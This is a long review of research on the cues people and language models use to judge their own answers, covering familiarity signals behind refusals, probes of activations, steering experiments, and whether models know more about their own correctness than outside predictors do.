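Problem-solving can go wrong in ways that a memory search can't, so the cues that help people judge their answers may differ. *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* (Ackerman, 2019) reviews research on the cues for reasoning. As in memory tasks, people are more confident when they answer quickly and when the considerations they weigh agree. They are also more confident when they have considered fewer alternatives, and when the reasoning is in familiar terms ("If someone cuts their finger, the finger will bleed") rather than nonsense words. This last difference remains even after researchers allow for differences in accuracy.

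Topolinski and Reber showed experimentally that speed affects these judgments. They presented a problem and then a possible solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Delaying the solution by an extra 50 to 300 milliseconds made people less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The problems were the same at both delays, so their difficulty can't explain the result.

People's faster answers are often more accurate, but people also use speed to judge their answers when it doesn't predict accuracy. Ackerman and Zalmanov gave people the same problems with either four options or a blank space for the answer. The longer people took, the less confident they were, to a similar extent in both formats. Accuracy also fell with solving time when people had four options, but it stayed at about 40% when they had a blank space, so there they should have been as confident in their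 slow answers as in their fast ones.

A cue can even lead people to the opposite of the correct judgment. People judge the scrambled word EDISEPO more likely to be solvable than IPSDEOE because it is easier to pronounce. Both are anagrams of "episode", but pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve because their letters are harder to rearrange.

Ackerman offers another reason why slow answers get low confidence. People may start a problem aiming to be very sure, then lower their standard as time passes and eventually give an answer they would have rejected earlier. Their low confidence would then partly reflect their decision about when to stop, and would not just be inferred from how long they took. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both could be true.

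Thinking for longer can also raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Shynkaruk and Thompson had people solve logic problems twice, first giving whatever answer came to mind and then taking as much time as they wanted. Confidence rose from the first answer to the second regardless of how much accuracy improved.

### Evidence after the answer

Further thought can help even after a person has chosen an answer. Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed in 2010 that people keep gathering evidence after choosing, and that their confidence reflects this later evidence too. In a simplified version of their model, evidence drifts toward the right answer at an average rate $\delta$, with random noise of size $\sigma$. The person answers as soon as the net evidence for either option reaches a threshold $\theta$.

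At that moment the balance favors the chosen answer by $\theta$ whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't distinguish the two. After a further time $\tau$, the balance averages $\theta+\delta\tau$ for right answers and $\theta-\delta\tau$ for wrong ones. Measured against the noise, the gap is

$$\frac{2\delta\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}=\frac{2\delta\sqrt{\tau}}{\sigma}.$$

Quadrupling the extra time therefore doubles the separation between right and wrong answers, but only if the person weighs the new evidence fairly. At the extreme, if someone takes all of it as support for the answer they already gave, the balance of evidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, so they become more confident but no better at spotting errors.

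People tend to favor evidence for a choice they have already made, at least when they were confident in it. Rollwage and colleagues reported in 2020 that after people made a confident choice about the direction of moving dots, they took account of later evidence that supported the choice and largely neglected evidence against it.

Asking people for reasons against their answer may help. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in 1980 with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers. In their first experiment, listing reasons for and against both answers before choosing made people's confidence more realistic. In the second, people chose first and then wrote down a reason for their answer, a reason against it, or both. Only writing a reason against their answer improved their confidence judgments. People seem to think of supporting reasons without prompting, so asking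 for one adds little.

This is mainly evidence about calibration, which would also improve if overconfident people lowered their confidence in all their answers. Discrimination improves only if reasons against an answer lower confidence more when the answer is wrong than when it is right. That will happen if good objections to right answers are harder to find, but an ingenious person may find plausible objections to any answer.

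### Training

Telling people that a cue misleads them usually does little, as the warnings about print size showed. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf, 2026) cites two studies in which warnings worked, both of which gave participants detailed, individually tailored information. It then tests whether showing people their own errors works better.

In the first of four experiments, 156 students at the University of Mannheim studied three lists of 40 words and predicted their recall of each word. Half the words were in large print, and students knew that they would see half of them a second time before the test. A second showing had a huge effect on recall and print size had very little. The predictions showed nearly the opposite pattern. Partial η², the share of variance an effect explains after setting other effects aside, makes the contrast clear:

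| | Effect on predictions | Effect on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Print size | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Second showing | 0.03 | 0.86 |

After each list, one group saw which words they had recalled, sorted by print size and number of showings. A second group saw the same table with their own predictions beside the words. A third saw the average results of earlier participants and an explanation of the usual mistakes, and a control group got no feedback. None of the three types of feedback corrected either mistake, and combining them in a second experiment didn't help. In the third experiment, Navarro-Báez and colleagues also explained the misleading experiences themselves, such as the feeling that large words are easier. Students then gave somewhat more weight to the second showing, but the fourth experiment didn't replicate this.

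The students had largely understood the feedback. After the second list in the fourth experiment, 90% of those who saw their own results correctly said that they had recalled more of the words they saw twice. But these students still adjusted their predictions no more than the control group did. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest that people learn the general rule but don't apply it to individual words, perhaps because the experience of studying each word is a more prominent cue.

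Practice helped a little, with or without feedback. In the fourth experiment, gamma rose from about 0.26 on the first list to 0.35 on the third, even though each list used new words. In all four experiments, a more sensitive regression analysis showed that predictions came to match recall more closely. The effect of print size also shrank in the three experiments that included the second showing as a valid cue. These gains appeared across three successive lists, which is little evidence about whether they last.

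It is unclear whether longer training helps. In 2019, Carpenter and colleagues reported that people rewarded for accurate confidence over several sessions became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Rouy and colleagues pointed out that the first session had offered no such reward, and that the instructions for the confidence scale didn't match the reward scheme. When they corrected both problems in a replication published in 2022, they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. Ackerman also cites findings that people's average confidence is more stable than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that success on one task may not carry over to another.

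In people too, better judgment might not lead to better decisions. In *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026) had some students predict how well they would recall words and others choose which words to study again. Cues affected the choices less than the predictions, and the direction of the effect varied between students. Some chose the kinds of words that tend to get low predictions, while others chose the kinds that tend to get high ones.

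### Predictions for any system that judges itself by cues

If a language model judges its answers by cues, as people do, thinking longer should help it tell right answers from wrong ones when the extra thinking produces something that differs between the two, such as a fresh attempt at the question or a check that can fail. Elaborating on an answer it already has should mostly make it more confident.

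When a system decides for itself when to stop thinking, longer thinking should go with lower confidence, because hard questions take longer. That relation should weaken or reverse when someone else sets the length. A system that always treated long thinking as a sign of difficulty would then be underconfident on easy questions it was made to think about for a long time.

Asking a model for objections to its answer should reduce overconfidence more than asking for support does. It should help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones only if the model finds better objections to the wrong ones. A misleading cue should lose some, but not all, of its influence when a better cue becomes available.

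If training teaches a system which cues mislead it, the system's general statements about itself will probably change more readily than its confidence in particular answers. A researcher could test for this after training by changing a misleading cue while keeping the question and answer the same. If the system's confidence still changes with the cue, the system has learned to describe the bias but not to correct it.

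## Which cues sway a model's confidence and its refusals?

Psychologists changed the print size of a word while keeping the word the same, and showed that people rely on print size. Such experiments are rarer for language models. Many studies show only that a feature of the question correlates with a model's confidence, refusals or errors, so they don't establish whether the model uses that feature as a cue.

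### Topic, question type and answer format

Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions correctly but only 20% of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. A judge that predicted correctness from the subject alone would get an AUROC of 0.85, although it couldn't tell apart two questions on the same subject. Question type can also help, because a guess is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on an open one.

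Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimate how much such features contribute. Researchers often train a probe on a model's activations just before it answers, and treat the probe's success as evidence that the model knows what it knows. But those activations also reflect the topic and type of the question. Seo and colleagues therefore train another classifier to predict the same model's errors from the output of sBERT, a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters that converts a text into numbers representing its meaning. sBERT stores few facts and has no information about the larger model. The AUROC of this classifier, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), estimates how well the question alone predicts errors. Subtracting it from the probe's AUROC leaves an estimate of what the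 model's own state adds:

$$A_{\text{model}} \approx A_{\text{activations}} - A_{\text{question}}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, this gives 0.8876 − 0.8261 = 0.0615. Since guessing scores 0.5, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. On the other five datasets, the AQE was between 0.67 and 0.70. Part of the AQE may come from faulty answer keys. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and a classifier can learn that answers to such questions tend to be marked wrong.

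Seo and colleagues then trained the classifiers on some topics and tested them on others, so that learning which topics were hard no longer helped. They did this for ParaRel and for Explain, which asks for longer answers.

| | Question alone (AQE) | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
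| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Both probes did much worse on new topics. The gap between them is harder to interpret, because it doubled on ParaRel but shrank by more than half on Explain. AUROC can't exceed 1, so when the question alone already gives 0.83, a probe has little room to improve on it. The two kinds of information also overlap, because when a model does badly on a topic, it has often learned little about it.

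The same distinction underlies Seo and colleagues' criticism of SelfAware, a 2023 dataset meant to test whether models know what they don't know. It labels questions as answerable or unanswerable, and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is unanswerable however much or little the model has read about mountains. A model can therefore get a perfect score by understanding the questions, without judging its own knowledge.

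These results show which cues a researcher's classifier can use, but the model itself may not rely on them. Some refusals do depend on topic. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions about things that don't exist, found that Google's Gemma models declined to give information about both invented and real medicines. Anyone who tested only invented medicines would wrongly conclude that Gemma had recognized them as invented.

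A cue can also push confidence in the wrong direction. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families stated more confidence in their fabrications than in their right answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. Ties aside, the fabrication had the higher confidence in about two pairs out of three. If the models had only lacked information about correctness, the AUROC would have been near 0.5. Some difference between the fabrications and the right answers must have raised confidence in the fabrications, but the comparison doesn't identify it.

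How well a model's self-rating predicts whether its answer is right also depends on the kind of task and on what the model is asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. For most models, effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence on average. Effort worked best for tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best for recall. However, effort ratings may not reflect any work the model did. A model may just give higher ratings to kinds of task that sound hard, which would raise the AUROC here because the researchers combined tasks of very different difficulty.

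### Familiar names

Researchers compare famous names with obscure and invented ones to test whether an unfamiliar name is a cue for models, as it is for people. The invented names have to look plausible, or a model could reject them by their form. *PhantomBench* (2026), for example, joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

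In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish language models about 504 athletes, writers, musicians and cities. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. A probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Simpler measures of how widely activity was spread across the model's neurons separated famous names from obscure ones almost as well, so the activations were not just reflecting odd spellings in the invented names. Name length doesn't explain the result either. The number of tokens in a name only weakly separated famous athletes from invented ones (an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words) and didn't separate writers or musicians at all, yet the probe did equally well on them.

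The signal probably reflects how much text about a name was in a model's training data. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, sorted 1,200 Polish names by their Wikipedia page views. In models trained heavily on Polish text, the signal rose with popularity, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In the more general Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, it hardly rose (0.11 at most). Two of the Polish models began as general models, and further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

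A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that affect what a model does. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In Google's Gemma 2, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Yellow Submarine" activated the first, while "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

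Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such features lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses by default, because a circuit that is on for any question pushes it to say that it has too little information. A name the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, activates features that switch this circuit off, and the model answers. The unknown name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit on, so the model declines. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in a version of Gemma 2 without chat training, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training may therefore have taught the model to base its refusals on a signal it already had.

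### A familiar name without the fact

This mechanism fails when a model recognizes a name but has not stored the fact requested. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model generates words that are likely given the person's profession or fame. The resulting answer is plausible and sounds as certain as a fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a landmark paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher.

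A model can recognize far more people than it can describe reliably. In Brzezinka's experiment, the familiarity signal was near its ceiling even in the smallest model. But when asked five times about each of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model described none of them correctly every time, and the largest did so for only 19. (With more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33.) Measures taken from the activations did not reliably separate the athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong, at least among these 42.

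Familiarity is still a useful cue, because models are usually more accurate about famous people. The largest of these Polish models correctly answered 6% of questions about the least-viewed tenth of names in Brzezinka's larger set and 68% about the most-viewed tenth. But familiarity can also mislead models, much as familiar prompts misled Schwartz and Metcalfe's participants.

A model can also contain the signal and fail to act on it. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among the four Polish models' 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about athletes who didn't exist. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models had the information needed for monitoring, but it had almost no effect on control.

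### Changing the signal directly

Researchers can use steering to change the familiarity signal inside a model without changing the question or what the model has learned. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma 2 model refused nearly all of their questions about unknown names, and also one about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player whom it declined to discuss without steering.

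In Brzezinka's work with Gemma 4 12B, steering toward unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering toward familiarity lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

These experiments are good evidence that familiarity influences refusals and isn't just correlated with them. They may exaggerate its usual influence, because the changes were very large. Ferrando and colleagues added activity about twice the size of the activations already there. Besides altering the model's judgment, steering with the unknown-name feature makes later parts of the model attend less to the name, which makes it harder for them to extract facts about it. A steered model may therefore refuse partly because it recalls less. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity similarly affects both people's judgments and their memory searches.

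### Familiar and repeated claims

Whole statements can be familiar or unfamiliar too. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements (for example, that Surat is in India) were true, false or neither. They then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some came from fiction (for example, that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean), and others used nonsense names (for example, that Norminsk is in Jamoates).

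When the added statements came from fiction, the typical model stopped accepting 17% to 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. When they used nonsense names, it stopped accepting just over half. This difference was also clear for word definitions, but less so for medical statements. The models hadn't lost any knowledge in between, so the added text must have changed their judgments.

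It is less certain whether its unfamiliarity was responsible. A hundred nonsense statements might make "neither true nor false" look like the expected reply, which the researchers counted as giving up the belief. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate familiarity from factors that go with it. They also varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the claim the model had to judge. For the claim's own familiarity, they have only a correlation. In 15 of the 21 models, the truths given up often involved rare concepts, such as ptomaine and nard.

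Repetition comes closer to the human experiments on fluency. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), an early test for this effect in a language model, gives the usual explanation that repeated statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. But a model might rate repeated statements higher on every scale, so such a test also has to include ratings of qualities other than truth.

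*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) made this comparison in simulations of social media, and the results differed between models:

| Change in rating after repetition | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 |

In Gemma, repetition raised ratings of truth more than ratings of importance, interest or sentiment, as the illusory truth effect predicts. In Qwen, importance rose even more than truth, which looks like a general tendency to rate repeated statements higher. GPT-5-nano's small changes were not statistically significant. Even Gemma's result may not involve fluency, because the repetition is part of the text the model reads, and on social media a repeated claim could be weak evidence that people believe it. The models were also rating statements supplied to them, not their own answers.

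### Length and wording

Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful correlation between the length of a question and a model's confidence on *GreekMMLU*, a benchmark of Greek exam questions. This held for a model specialized in Greek and for general ones such as Llama 3.1 70B.

Other differences between the questions could still be hiding an effect of length. The secondary-school questions averaged 747 characters, about seven times as many as the professional ones, partly because some included long reading passages. A passage that contains the answer should raise confidence, which could cancel out any drop caused by length. Adding irrelevant text to the same questions would be a better test.

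Rewording comes closer to such a test because it doesn't change the facts a question asks for. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how stable stated confidence was on four sets of factual questions, with 1 as perfect stability. Average stability was 0.986 when the instruction for answering changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. Brzezinka changed the question's language, from "Kim jest…?" to "Who is…?", but kept the Polish names. A probe trained on one language kept at least 96% of its AUROC in the other, so the familiarity signal depends mostly on the name.

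Wording may matter more in the model's own text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links confidence to particular phrases in the chain of thought.

### Similar cues, different processes

No one seems to have run an exact counterpart of the font-size experiment on language models. Such an experiment would change how readily a model produces an answer, without adding evidence or changing what the model has learned, and then measure the model's confidence. A researcher could adapt Kelley and Lindsay's experiment, in which people read a list of answers before a test, by mentioning a wrong answer in an unrelated passage before asking the model the question. If this raised the token probability of the wrong answer, the researcher could check whether the model's stated confidence in it rose too.

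Such an experiment might well find no effect, because a model may not judge an answer by how easily it produced it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested for something similar by altering a model's activations just before it started its answer. Those activations directly determine the answer's first token, but altering them did not change the confidence the model stated afterwards. Activations after the answer did affect stated confidence, which suggests that the model evaluates the finished answer separately.

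A cue that largely determines whether a model answers may have much less influence on how sure it claims to be. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature, refusals rose to almost 100%. They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name. Steering shifted its answer in the expected direction, but only slightly when they amplified the known-name feature for unknown names.

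## Does a model know anything about its own knowledge that an outsider does not?

How familiar a name is to a model depends on what that model has read, so familiarity could give it information about its own knowledge that an outsider lacks. But models train on much the same text, and Michael Jordan is familiar to all of them. A model that answers questions about Jordan and declines questions about an unknown name may be using only information that another model could supply. Researchers therefore test for privileged access by comparing the model with an outsider.

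### Comparing a model with an outsider

Suppose researchers want to test model A. They mark its answers to many questions, then train a predictor that reads A's internal states as A processes a question and estimates whether A will get it right. They train another predictor on the same marked answers, but this one reads the internal states of a different model, B, as B processes the same question. The self-advantage is

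$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}(A\to A)-\mathrm{AUROC}(B\to A),$$

where each arrow runs from the model that supplies the states to the model whose correctness is at issue.

Both predictors can learn that A is weak on history or that questions about exact dates are error-prone, but only the one that reads A's states could detect that A has just recalled something. A positive $\Delta$ is therefore evidence of privileged access, provided that B understands the questions as well as A does. If B is a weaker model, the predictor that reads A's states may do better even if A has no private information.

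### No advantage on ordinary tests

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used whole models as the predictors. They fine-tuned each one to say whether a named model would answer, or had answered, an exam question correctly, and took the probability of "yes" as its prediction. The largest pair was Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their AUROCs were:

| Predictor → model predicted | Question only | Question and answer |
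|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama → Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Averaging the self-advantage over the two models cancels out Qwen's general strength as a predictor. When the predictor sees only the question, the average is about 0.01, which could easily be noise. When it also sees the answer, the average is slightly negative, possibly because a model that gave a wrong answer is inclined to accept it again, while a different model may reject it.

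Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy. Without seeing the answer, Llama was right 77.6% of the time when predicting whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen was right 78.2% of the time when predicting the same about Llama. We can learn little from these figures because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" would be as accurate.

Fine-tuning might obscure a model's access to its own states, so they also compared five models without fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 for the other four models and 0.79 for itself. Gemma 3 4B was also worst at predicting its own correctness. Mistral 7B was best at predicting its own, with an AUROC of 0.63, but all the other models predicted Mistral's correctness better. Across five model families, with sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, Xiao and colleagues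 found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own correctness.

An outsider can also make up for a lack of access with better records. A Qwen3 8B model trained on the marked answers of eight models predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama after training on its own marked answers.

### How agreement can hide a private signal

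Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can miss privileged access because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded at the end of each question, before the model answered. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

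Suppose that B's activations contain no information except whether B will be right. They would still correctly predict whether A is right on 80% of the factual questions. B's private signal can therefore substitute for A's, and the comparison can show no difference even though each model has a private signal.

Ashuach and colleagues found no general self-advantage either when they pooled all questions. Only Gemma 2 9B had one on factual questions, and its activations also predicted the other models well, which suggests that they were more informative in general.

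They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe on the outside model's activations could then have learned to reverse that model's signal about its own correctness. On the factual questions, each model's own activations now beat the best outsider's in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. In mathematics, the outsiders did about as well or better.

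Ashuach and colleagues also added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a model to predict and an outsider. The table gives the self-advantage in AUROC on the questions where models disagreed, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and the other three datasets contain factual questions.

| | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
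|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The larger model followed the same pattern on two of the three factual datasets. At each probe's best layer, its advantage was significant only on HotpotQA (0.045).

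Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that using the model's own activations closes about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1. If the outsider scores 0.50, this raises the score to 0.525, a gain of 2.5 points rather than 5.

The outsiders scored close to 0.5 on these questions. The published differences and percentages imply that probes on the models' own activations scored only between about 0.48 and 0.57, so even a probe with access to A's activations could barely predict which of these questions A would get right. Low scores are expected, because a question's general difficulty can't indicate which of two models will answer it correctly.

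The design may also exaggerate the advantage. B's probe learned to predict A's success from signs of B's success, but on these questions A always fails when B succeeds. Part of the gap may therefore arise because B's activations lead B's probe to wrong predictions, rather than because A's activations help A's probe. That would require B's activations to carry a signal specific to B, so the experiment is better evidence that such signals exist than that they are useful.

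### Why facts and not mathematics?

The difference makes sense if the private signal concerns memory retrieval. Whether a model can recall the director of a minor film depends on whether its training text contained the name and whether the model retained it. Two equally capable models can differ on this, and an outsider can't tell from the question which of them has stored the name. Retrieval also begins while the model is still processing the question. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and grew in later layers.

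In mathematics, much of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, and another competent model can recognize it. Mistakes specific to A, such as a slip in its working, happen after the probe reads A's activations, when the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. The result therefore doesn't show that a model lacks private information about its mathematics once it has done the work.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test on models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of the answer, when most answers had not yet stated a result, a probe on the activations predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier given the question and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. But across questions, the probe did not beat every method that used only the text, and a fine-tuned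 language model predicted better from the text than the simple classifier did. The activations also contained information about which of two answers to the same question was right, which cannot be predicted from the question's difficulty.

How much activations add to information visible from outside also depends on the task. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the models' outputs raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama, but by less than 0.005 on a task where the outputs already allowed nearly perfect prediction. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by at most three percentage points over features of the question, which was within the noise.

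### What the private signal might be

A model might have information about how firmly it favors one answer, but not about whether that answer is true. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions followed the models' actual accuracy. On less similar ones, they followed consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

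Yax and colleagues call the tracking of accuracy "third-person" metacognition, because an outsider could learn the same thing from the model's record. They call the tracking of consistency "first-person", because it reflects the model's own state. The tracking of consistency carried over to new subjects, but the tracking of accuracy largely did not.

Consistency is a misleading sign of knowledge when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 of a model's sampled answers were wrong. The model's trained feeling-of-knowing score averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when nearly all of them agreed. Koriat's self-consistency model predicts that people will also be more confident in wrong answers they give consistently.

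Consistency is also private only in a limited sense. An observer cannot measure it from a single answer, but can measure it directly by asking the question 16 times.

How similar the outsider is to the model also matters. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities that they and other models assigned to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the general similarity between models would predict. Ashuach and colleagues tested outsiders from different model families or generations. A more similar model, trained on nearly the same text, might have stored nearly the same facts and so reduced the small advantage they found.

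### Answering or delegating

Probes show what a researcher can extract from a model, but not whether the model acts on it. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a game based on studies of animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. (This is not the Ackerman who reviewed cues for reasoning.) Each of 17 models first answered science or general-knowledge questions, which measured its accuracy without help. It then saw how a fictional teammate had done on 50 other questions. In the game itself, the model could answer each question or delegate it to the teammate, and its goal was to maximize the team's correct answers.

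A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for the subject, the answer type or human-rated difficulty (depending on the dataset), the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

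After these controls, many models were still more likely to answer the questions they had got right alone. The relation was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. A model may use its confidence well even when that confidence is a poor guide to the truth, so Ackerman also measured how widely each model's token probabilities were spread over the answer options when it answered alone. This measure of uncertainty predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

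The models also misused cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating questions that they were relatively good at. Several models, for example, delegated more when the answer was a number, even though they did better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

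Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may not remove every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models on which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. A model might also answer simply because one candidate answer is highly probable, without separately judging its confidence, since the candidate answers and the option to delegate compete to be its next token. In a variant where models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, the effect shrank but generally remained.

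Agreement among models is a further problem, because when a question is hard for most models in a way that its length and subject don't reveal, any capable model might recognize this and delegate. Ackerman's controls are much cruder than another model's activations. A stricter analysis would also control for whether a second model got the question right, or look only at questions on which the two models disagree.

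Ackerman's other game tests whether models can predict their own answers. Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that could predict its own answer would avoid it. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to answer again, but at best about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain.

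Decisions to delegate are also easy to sway. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, added one sentence to the end of reasoning models' reasoning, such as "I do not feel confident in my answer." Across nine open models and two tasks, sentences expressing doubt led to more delegation than sentences expressing confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

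A model with a usable signal of its own could ignore the added doubt on questions it had solved and act on it for the rest. But a median of only 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do alone, two percentage points more than if the changes had been made at random. Any private information the models had did little to protect their decisions from a misleading sentence, though the experiment doesn't show that they had none.

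### Having a signal and reporting it

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read both a model's accuracy and its stated confidence from its activations, but along almost perpendicular directions, so a change along one would barely affect a reading along the other. The accuracy signal was present even when no one had asked about confidence, but the model's stated confidence largely did not reflect it.

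A model's decision to abstain may draw on internal signals that token probabilities don't capture. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, although stated confidence was less accurate than token probabilities. This suggests that the models used some internal evaluation of their answers, but not that the evaluation contained anything an outsider couldn't work out.

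Most of the tests that read activations used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and researchers outside the companies usually can't read the activations of the leading commercial models. The few results from larger open models don't suggest that the private signal grows with size. In Ackerman's games, newer and more capable models generally did better, but all of them date from 2024 or 2025. Their improvement could also reflect a better sense of which questions are hard for everyone, which a larger outsider has too. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3 32B as an outsider, two of the nine factual advantages of the smaller models were no longer statistically significant.

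## How does a model produce a stated confidence, and what does it track?

Researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether its answer is likely to be right, but the model's stated confidence reflects only part of that information. To learn what else affects stated confidence, they have studied when the model forms it, which parts of the text it depends on, and what it predicts besides correctness.

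### One signal or two

Theories of human confidence are either first-order or second-order. In a first-order account, the signal used to choose an answer also determines the person's confidence in it. In a second-order account, such as Fleming and Daw's, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the person has chosen it.

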